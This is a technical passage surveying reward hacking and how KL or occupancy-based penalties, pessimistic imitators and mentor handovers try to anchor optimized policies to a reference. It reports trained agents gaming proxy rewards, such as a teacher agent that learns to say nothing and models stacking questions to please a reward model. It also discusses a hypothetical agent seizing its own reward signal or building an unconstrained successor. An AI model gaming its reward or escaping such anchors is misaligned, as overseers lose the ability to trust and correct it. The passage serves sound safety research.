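Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
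| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO held up far better with a weak penalty or long training. However, the same $\beta$ means a stricter penalty in χPO, which also stayed much closer to the reference in KL. The best results for the two methods differ by less than the margin of error. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is more forgiving of a badly chosen setting, but not that it produces a better model when both methods are well tuned.

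*SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to preference data with privacy protections or corrupted labels. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) compare χPO with their own method, PEPO, which trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours answers that have a reasonable probability under all of them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, at each method's best point in training, χPO beat the initial model 70.7% of the time for Llama-3-8B and 82.8% for Mistral-7B, while PEPO reached 76.1% and 87.2%.

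Barla and colleagues attribute the gap to the source of the data. They used a popular dataset whose answers came from many models, including GPT-4, rather than the model being trained. An answer can then be common under the reference but absent from the comparisons, so staying close to the reference no longer keeps the policy where the learned reward is accurate. PEPO can be used without knowing where the answers came from, but its guarantee covers only problems small enough to list every prompt and answer in a table.

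## Measuring distance in actions or in visited states

An insulin controller can choose nearly the same doses as its reference and still push a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues found this in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, where the true reward was a standard measure of health risk and the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin. The trained controller tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference each time, which left the patient's typical glucose levels abnormal. The usual penalty in RLHF compares the actions two policies choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues propose also comparing the situations the policies reach.

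### How small changes add up

Suppose each dosing decision has a 1% chance of causing lasting high glucose in a healthy patient, and a new controller raises this to 2%. The KL divergence is only about 0.004 nats per decision, but after 100 decisions the chance that the patient is still healthy is 13% instead of 37%.

The distance per decision can be arbitrarily small. With chances of 0.01% and 0.02% over 10,000 decisions, the patient's prospects are almost the same as before, but the KL divergence per decision is only about 0.00004 nats. If the objective averages both reward and penalty over all the decisions, the penalty shrinks to almost nothing while the harm stays the same size.

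Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that penalties on actions can't guarantee an improvement. For any divergence in a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, and any penalty strength, there is a task where some policy raises the penalized proxy reward but does worse than the reference on the true reward. The task depends on the penalty, so the theorem doesn't mean that such penalties always fail in practice.

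### A guarantee for correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues compare visited states using GAIL's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1 and written $\mu_\pi(s,a)$. A policy's average reward $J$ is then the reward averaged over $\mu_\pi$.

Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy reward and $R$ the true reward, with standard deviations $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ under the reference. Their condition for a reasonable proxy, a positive correlation with the true reward over the reference's behaviour, is then

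$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] > 0.$$

The two rewards may disagree completely in states the reference never visits. A learned reward model qualifies if it is accurate enough on the reference's behaviour. For example, if its average squared error there is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least 0.9.

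In this notation, a policy optimized for such a proxy has hacked it if $J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)$. A policy that gains nothing from the proxy but does no worse than the reference on $R$ hasn't hacked it.

The main theorem covers any policy that avoids states and actions the reference never visits:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

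The left side is the gain in true reward, and the first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations. The second term is the most that proxy errors could have contributed to the proxy gain. It grows with the distance between the two occupancy measures and shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1. The proof takes the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has variance $1-r^2$, and applies the same Cauchy–Schwarz step used for the general chi-squared bound.

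Suppose a policy has raised the proxy by 1.8 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 4. With $r = 0.8$, the true reward has risen by at least (1.8 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.75 standard deviations. With $r = 0.3$, the bound is about −0.36, so the true reward may have fallen.

Maximizing the right side amounts to maximizing

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

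Copying the reference makes the bound zero, so a system that exactly maximizes the bound never does worse than the reference, though it may not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks where some policy does better than the reference but no policy has a positive bound.

The three-action example violates the theorem's assumption because the covariance of proxy and true reward under the reference is about −0.37. Capping the proxy at 2 raises the covariance to about +0.04, so the theorem applies. The best policy under the theorem's penalty is then the quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. Its true reward is 1.48, above the theorem's guaranteed minimum of 1.26.

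Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by working out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. If $g$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}}) - g^2}$$

standard deviations. This raises the guarantee in the example with $r = 0.8$ from 0.75 to about 0.92. For the capped three-action example, it gives exactly 1.48. But both bounds need the correlation with the true reward, which in this example depends heavily on an action that the reference takes once in a thousand times.

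### Estimating the distance

Developers usually can't compute how often a policy visits each state, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the distance with a discriminator, as GAIL does. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

Each round of training starts by recording episodes from both the current policy and the reference. The discriminator $\hat d(s,a)$ learns to tell them apart, and if training succeeds fully, its output equals $\ln(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}})$. The average of $e^{\hat d}-1$ over the current policy's behaviour then estimates the chi-squared divergence, written $\widehat{\chi^2}$. Finally, PPO trains the policy on the proxy reward minus a deduction for each state and action:

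$$\text{deduction} = \lambda\cdot\frac{e^{\hat d(s,a)}}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the estimated divergence is 4, a policy that takes some action in some state 20 times as often as the reference loses 0.1/2 × 20 = 1 point. A system that drives its patient's glucose up loses reward for being in the high-glucose state, even if each dose that led there was ordinary.

The estimate can be poor. Laidlaw and colleagues had to cap the deduction because numerical errors otherwise stopped training. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trains the discriminator too little in each round, so the policy still visits some states that the reference never reached. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced those visits. In two of their environments the discriminator flagged no such visits, but they note that it may have missed rare ones.

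### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic and insulin simulations and three other settings. In a simulated pandemic, an agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy ignores political downsides. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. In the RLHF test, the proxy is a reward model built on a 70-million-parameter language model, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters serves as the true reward.

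The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no anchor | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
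| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | same as actions | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | same as actions | 9.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

For glucose, a chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions closed about 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. Neither action-level penalty beat the reference. Switching the penalty from actions to states mattered much more here than switching it from KL to chi-squared. But in traffic, penalties on actions did nearly as well as the best alternative. In the pandemic, even the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap.

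Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's coefficient by the true reward it produced, which a designer couldn't see. This can't explain why action-level penalties failed for glucose, since none of the 21 settings they tried beat the reference, but it makes the successful penalties look easier to use than they are. Only three of the seven strengths tried for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions beat the reference. The policy scored −164 with the weakest penalty and −113 with the strongest. An exact penalty at the highest strength should have kept the policy close to the reference, so the estimated one probably disrupted training.

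Liu and colleagues say that choosing the assumed correlation by true reward is infeasible in practice, so they choose the one whose trained policy has the best worst-case reward. Their policies had competitive true rewards and better worst-case rewards than ORPO's, but they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose the correlation.

### When no penalty strength works

A single penalty weight $\lambda$ has to rule out the hack without also ruling out real improvements. Suppose the reference has a proxy reward of 10, a better policy has 14 at distance 2, and a hack has 16 at distance 4. The better policy beats the reference if $\lambda$ is below 4/2 = 2, and beats the hack if $\lambda$ is above 2/2 = 1, so any value between 1 and 2 works. But if the hack's proxy reward is 30, $\lambda$ has to be above 8 for the better policy to beat the hack and still below 2 for it to beat the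 reference, so no value works.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) checked how often a workable penalty strength exists in four grid worlds. They compared a safe reference policy, a policy trained on the flawed reward and one trained on the true reward, using distances between visited states and actions. In a game about collecting diamonds and avoiding rocks, no strength worked in any of ten runs. In the other three worlds, a workable strength existed in 0–60%, 0–30% and 40–100% of runs, depending on the divergence and on how they added randomness to the policies.

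This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the system won't fall below the reference. It may also explain why Laidlaw and colleagues got such good results on the tomato task. Their reference was a policy trained on the true reward that took a random action 10% of the time, so the best policy was always close to it. In Opryshko and colleagues' version, the reference was trained in a simpler world without the trap, and a workable strength existed in at most 30% of runs.

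### Robots that plan against a learned reward

A robot can also exploit a reward without further training, by searching for plans that score well. Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested such a planner in *Goodhart in the Planner*. At each step, it takes a plan from a policy cloned from recorded behaviour, makes 256 noisy copies, each 20 actions long, and scores them with a reward model trained on preference labels. It then averages the copies with weights proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ and carries out the first action of the averaged plan.

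These weights maximize a reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, with the noisy copies as the reference. Lowering $\lambda$, the temperature, makes the search harder. The planner used the true simulator to predict the effects of its actions, so errors in the predicted physics could not cause failures.

The table gives average true returns for two simulated walkers and two robot-arm tasks.

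| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search, λ = 3 | Hard search, λ = 0.01 | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

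In every row, hard search against the learned reward did worse than the cloned policy. With human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it every time. Hopper lost return even with the true reward, because it fell over in ways that can't be foreseen with a 20-step plan. But search helped in a window-opening task, raising the return from 295 to between 375 and 392.

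The human labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that the person could decide. But the person couldn't decide 55 of the 300 pairs, and the planner needed the correct order for close pairs like these. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs.

Accuracy on held-out labels was generally a poor way to detect problems with the reward model. The model trained on 500 drawer labels ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. A correlation that low nearly fails the condition in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Bakshi and Bose prove a similar result for a single planning step. When only the spread of the scorer's errors is known, guaranteeing a gain requires a positive correlation between scores and true returns across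 the planner's proposals.

The failures also depended on which states the robot reached. In all but one of the settings where search made results worse, the reward model ranked proposals less accurately in the states that hard search visited than in those the cloned policy visited. On the plate task, choosing by score still improved the 20-step plans on average, and the losses came from effects beyond those 20 steps. Limiting how far each choice departs from the reference doesn't prevent failures of this kind.

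Bakshi and Bose's safest fix estimates the correlation by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's proposals. If the reward model orders 60% of them correctly, the estimated correlation is about 0.31. At 50%, the estimate is zero and the planner stops searching. Otherwise, the planner uses chi-squared weights with a temperature based on the estimate. This rule succeeded in all 150 arm runs, with average returns of 840 and 852 on the drawer and 959 on the plate. Running the cloned policy alone would have done better in all three cases.

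For these runs, Bakshi and Bose ranked the 100 pairs by true return, which a deployed robot wouldn't know. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked them instead, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because the person and the reward model shared mistakes. When a different person ranked them, it opened in all 10. Collecting labels where the planner goes helped more. When half of the 500 drawer labels came from its own episodes, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. Subtracting a penalty where several reward models disagreed raised this to 975, above the cloned policy's score.

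### Single replies and agents that use tools

For a chatbot that writes one reply, the two ways of measuring distance agree. The state is the prompt, which the model doesn't influence, so the policies can differ only in their replies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergences also match if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Moving the KL penalty from actions to visited states therefore can't fix a failure in this setting. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports one such failure, in which models trained with KL weights from 0 to 0.1 all showed similar reward hacking when a stronger judge evaluated them.

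*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes a different set-up, for agents that use tools. The model writes an action, such as a block of code, and the environment returns the output. Tests then check the environment's final state, regardless of how the agent reached it. If the state is defined as the whole transcript, the two KL divergences still agree, because the tools' outputs have the same probabilities under both policies, so those probabilities cancel.

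The two distances differ when the state is, for example, the contents of a database. Many transcripts can produce the same database, so a penalty on tokens also counts harmless changes of wording. The penalty for deleting a table may be no larger than the penalty for an unusual turn of phrase. The KL summed over all tokens is an upper limit on the KL between the resulting databases, but averaging it per token can hide a slow drift, as in the insulin example.

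Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two kinds of penalty to diverge for such agents but didn't test them. The closest experiment on language models is in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), where a model continued its own conversations over several turns during training. The model still learned to game the reward model, partly with the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as stacking up questions. The proposed remedy is a judge that checks every reply against a list of known tricks, so the experiment doesn't compare the two distances.

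Some theoretical work does track visited states. *TeamTR* (2026) bounds how far those states can shift in teams of language-model agents when token-level KL is limited. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar bound for the text within one turn, holding the earlier history fixed. Both compare a policy with the one just before an update, so like PPO's step limit, their bounds don't keep an agent near its original reference.

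## When the reference is itself a learned model

When its reference is a model trained on human text, a KL penalty has the same weakness as a quantilizer, because it keeps the new policy close to the model rather than to the people who wrote the text. Cohen and colleagues argue in "RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" that this gap can defeat the penalty. A model that is properly uncertain about people assigns some probability to things they would never do, and a reward maximizer can exploit that. Robotics researchers have encountered the opposite problem, where the model is far too certain in situations it has never seen.

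### Close to the model, far from the person

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so if two towns each lie within 10 km of a third, they lie within 20 km of each other. KL divergence does not obey it, as Cohen and colleagues show with a coin example.

Suppose a trusted coin never lands heads, and a learned model of it gives heads a 1% chance. KL(trusted‖model) is only about 0.01 nats. If a policy copies the model, KL(policy‖model) is 0, but KL(policy‖trusted) is infinite.

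Imitation training keeps KL(trusted‖model) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖model) small, but neither limits KL(policy‖trusted), which is the divergence the designer cares about. For example, suppose the model gives a coin about a 1% chance of landing heads, and heads earns a reward. A policy can then land heads half the time with a KL(policy‖model) of only 1.6 nats.

### Why a careful imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

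More data might improve the coin model, but the paper's main theorem concerns a case where more data hardly helps. The imitator in this case is idealized. It assigns a weight to every computer program that could be producing the observed actions, favoring shorter programs, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is impossible to run in full, but theorists use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

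In a simplified case, an imitator has two hypotheses. Either people always act normally, or they act normally until the first snowfall and then press a red button forever. The imitator starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the normal hypothesis and observes a million actions, all before any snow falls. Both hypotheses predict these actions equally well, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1, and another million actions without snow would not change them.

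When snow falls, the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,001 to pressing the button. A policy that presses it incurs a penalty of ln 1,001, or about 6.9 nats. That press also rules out the normal hypothesis, so the imitator then assigns probability 1 to every later press, and those presses add no penalty.

In the theorem, $U$ is the utility the agent maximizes and $E$ is an event that has never happened before. For every program the imitator considers, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then follows a near-optimal policy $\pi^*$ for $U$. The number of extra bits is at most

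$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d.$$

Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes or recognizes something. The number $s$ tells the search for $\pi^*$ when it has found a good enough policy, and $d$ is a constant for the search itself, which Cohen and colleagues describe as small. Each extra bit halves a program's initial weight, and nothing observed before $E$ can separate the two programs. The switching programs therefore keep at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, so the imitator $\xi$ gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi^*$ gives it. It follows that

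$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\xi) \le \Delta \ln 2.$$

If the switch takes 100 extra bits, it costs at most 69 nats, whether the agent then acts for a day or a century. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit of 144 nats, but the proof supports the tighter one.)

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data matters only because it leaves fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, so new events take longer to describe. This effect is extremely weak, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. The paper compares this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The clock reaching a certain time also counts as an event, and it can be simple to describe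 even if the time is far off, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. An agent could imitate the reference perfectly until such a moment, using none of its KL budget, and then use all of it.

A perfect optimizer with a budget above the bound must do at least as well on $U$ as $\pi^*$ does. Whether that is dangerous depends on $U$. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently get the highest reward only by taking control of its own reward signal. Adding up rewards takes a very short program, so $K(U)$ would be small. But the theorem doesn't give a safe or unsafe budget for any real language model, because nobody knows the lengths involved and no real model is a Solomonoff inductor.

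### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice by training an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the agent's reference. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

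The usual penalty, with a fixed weight on each token, proved hard to tune. Once the agent found a strategy that scored well enough, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers instead built a network that stays within a KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised the budget to 10 or 20 nats.

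The agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many more of them fit into one conversation. Forty empty replies earn 20 points, while ten delighted ones earn at most 10. With 20 nats, the agent also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it produced silence less reliably.

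GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons each side won, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral v. 10-nat agent | 84.7% v. 15.3% | 71.0% v. 29.0% |
| Mixtral v. 20-nat agent | 88.7% v. 11.3% | 96.0% v. 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 82.3% v. 17.7% | 85.7% v. 14.3% |

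The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. After several empty lines, Mixtral predicts more of them, so staying silent uses almost none of the budget, as with the later button presses.

A per-token KL figure hides this. A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages 0.08 nats per token, which sounds strict. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same total budget, the average halved, but the behaviour moved no closer to Mixtral's. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Averaging hides one large change at the start here, just as it hid many small changes that added up in the insulin example, so total KL is the better guide in both cases.

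With a total of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly say nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They infer that the agent is probably further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model of them.

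They didn't measure that distance, though, so the experiment can't separate errors in the reference from ordinary over-optimization of a bad score. Even if the reference modeled people perfectly, a limit of 20 nats would allow anything that people do once in 485 million conversations. The experiment also leaves out parts of the theory. No new event triggers the switch, and the theorem relies on behavior being simple because it is optimal, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The evidence comes from six training runs, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had earned much less reward than the others. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a reward maximizer can push a language model into a simple, repetitive pattern without moving it far from the reference, and that the model then sustains the pattern.

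One reader of the paper compared the result to adversarial images, where tiny changes to a picture fool a classifier. The reader suggested measuring closeness at several scales, so that a conversation must look normal both token by token and in summary. The reader noted that a penalty for diverging from the real trusted policy should do this automatically, but developers have only a learned model of that policy.

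The paper describes all leading language models as trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive model. That description fits RLHF better than newer methods. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert notes that reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers has its own regularization practices.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed repair changes the reference and keeps the penalty. It uses an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed to underestimate every probability. The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by their current weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it:

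$$\nu_\alpha(a) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\alpha} \nu(a),$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\alpha$ is the set of hypotheses it kept. When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask the demonstrator what to do.

Suppose that under one hypothesis a person goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, and under another the person goes left 50%, goes right 40% and presses the red button 10%. The pessimistic imitator goes left 50% of the time, goes right 40% and asks for help 10%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weighted the two hypotheses equally would press the button 5% of the time. In the snowfall example, if both hypotheses are in the set, they predict no action in common once it snows, so the imitator asks for help and the person's answer resolves the disagreement.

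If the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses it keeps, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Density ratios measured against it are then at least as large as those measured against the trusted policy, so for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\nu_\alpha) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{trusted}}).$$

A KL limit relative to the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. Any finite limit rules out actions the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues sum this up as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

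The demonstrator stays in the set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is the imitator's initial weight on it. If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a billion, the chance that the demonstrator ever drops out is at most 0.1%. But a designer has to guess $w$ to choose $\alpha$, and has to include the true demonstrator among the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic.

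Help also becomes rarer over time. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big).$$

With two actions and the same $w$ and $\alpha$, the right side is about $5 \times 10^{34}$. The bound shows that the requests eventually fade, but not that they fade within any useful time.

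The imitator's requests for help faded much faster in a toy example, where it took over from a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients. Each client would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, which was roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

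No practical version exists for language models. Cohen and colleagues mention that a group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

*Consensus sampling* works along these lines and needs only models whose probabilities a program can compute. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), the algorithm picks one of $k$ models at random, draws an answer from it, and accepts the answer with probability

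$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities for the answer}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

After $R$ rejections, the method gives no answer. With $s = 1$ and a single round, it returns each answer with exactly the lowest probability that any model assigns it, which is the pessimistic imitator's rule. More rounds make refusals rarer but can make a bad answer up to $R$ times as likely. The method does little to protect against a mistake that all the models share.

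*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the KL penalty and makes the agent pessimistic. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of $-L$ is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or below. With $L = 999$, a 0.2% chance of getting the worst reward from then on is enough to trigger the handover.

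Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if $L$ is large enough, the optimizing part of the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the $L$ required. The agent hands control to a mentor less and less often, and in the long run it does at least about as well as its best mentor. But it avoids good surprises along with bad ones, and it might build a successor without the handcuffs. Like the pessimistic imitator, the agent is a theoretical design that nobody can yet run, and the paper reports no experiments.

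Another reader of the original proposal objected that such schemes work only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't, since a person could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they wouldn't have taken the steps towards it themselves. Someone else replied that if past rewards are a good enough guide to new situations, past behaviour might be too. In a discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a commenter said that staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack" than working out what one actually cares about and optimizing that.

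### When the reference is too certain

The theorem assumes an imitator that represents its own uncertainty accurately. Neural networks often don't, as *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found with simulated robots. The reference, trained by behaviour cloning, drew each action from a bell curve with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. Near the demonstrations, $\sigma_0$ was reasonable. Away from them, it should have grown because the network had no data there, but it shrank almost to zero.

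For a new policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12.$$

Suppose the policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean differs from the reference's by 0.5. The divergence is about 1.6 nats if the reference's standard deviation $\sigma_0$ is 0.5, 12.5 nats if it is 0.1, and nearly 1,300 nats if it is 0.01. The pull toward the reference grows in proportion to $1/\sigma_0^2$, so it is strongest where the reference has little basis for its predictions. Training then becomes unstable, or the robot learns to copy bad predictions.

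Rudner and colleagues confirmed the cause by keeping the reference's average actions fixed and changing only its spread. Smaller spreads produced larger penalties, larger gradients and worse results. When the spread was smaller still, the numbers grew too large for the computer to represent.

Their remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. They compared it with other estimates of uncertainty on a task where a simulated hand opens a door, using the same average actions for every reference. With the Gaussian process, the trained policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With the neural alternatives, including groups of networks, it succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. Every neural reference had a minimum spread, but that didn't prevent the poor results. The difference was smaller in a running task with 15 demonstrations,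 where groups of networks were competitive.

The door result suggests that approximating the pessimistic imitator with several networks may fail. The approach needs the networks to disagree in unfamiliar situations, but these networks were often confident there.

The two lines of work recommend opposite responses to uncertainty. A reference with a wide spread lets the robot explore where the demonstrations give no guidance, which Rudner and colleagues consider a benefit. Cohen and colleagues consider the same freedom the loophole. A simulated hand that drops a pen can try again, but an agent acting in the world may not be able to undo its first mistake, so asking for help is worth the delay.

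*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) also favours the wider reference, but as a starting point for further training rather than an anchor. It shows that ordinary cloning can leave out actions the demonstrator would take, so later training can't build on them. Training a policy to reflect every behaviour consistent with the demonstrations fixes this without lowering initial performance, and led to significantly better results after reinforcement learning on simulated and real robots. Such a policy is close to the Bayesian imitator that Cohen and colleagues advise against using as an anchor.

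## Experiments on over-optimization with and without an anchor

Testing whether an anchor prevents over-optimization requires a measure of true reward, which developers lack in practice. Most experiments therefore use a large model or an exact checker as a stand-in for the true reward, and train the policy on a score that is easier to compute but less accurate. Results differ on how much a KL penalty helps. It has helped most where the score was easy to exploit, and in some tests it only slowed training.

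### Gold reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 against the proxy models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling. Gold scores rose at first and later fell, while proxy scores kept rising.

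Two short formulas fit the gold scores. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the method and the proxy, the gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, so a training run that peaked at 20 nats would be back where it started at about 148 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, and Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. They fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

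Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one at various strengths, the policy settled closer to the reference. At any given distance from it, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized runs, as the mathematics would suggest, but the same gold scores. The researchers compare the penalty's effect to early stopping.

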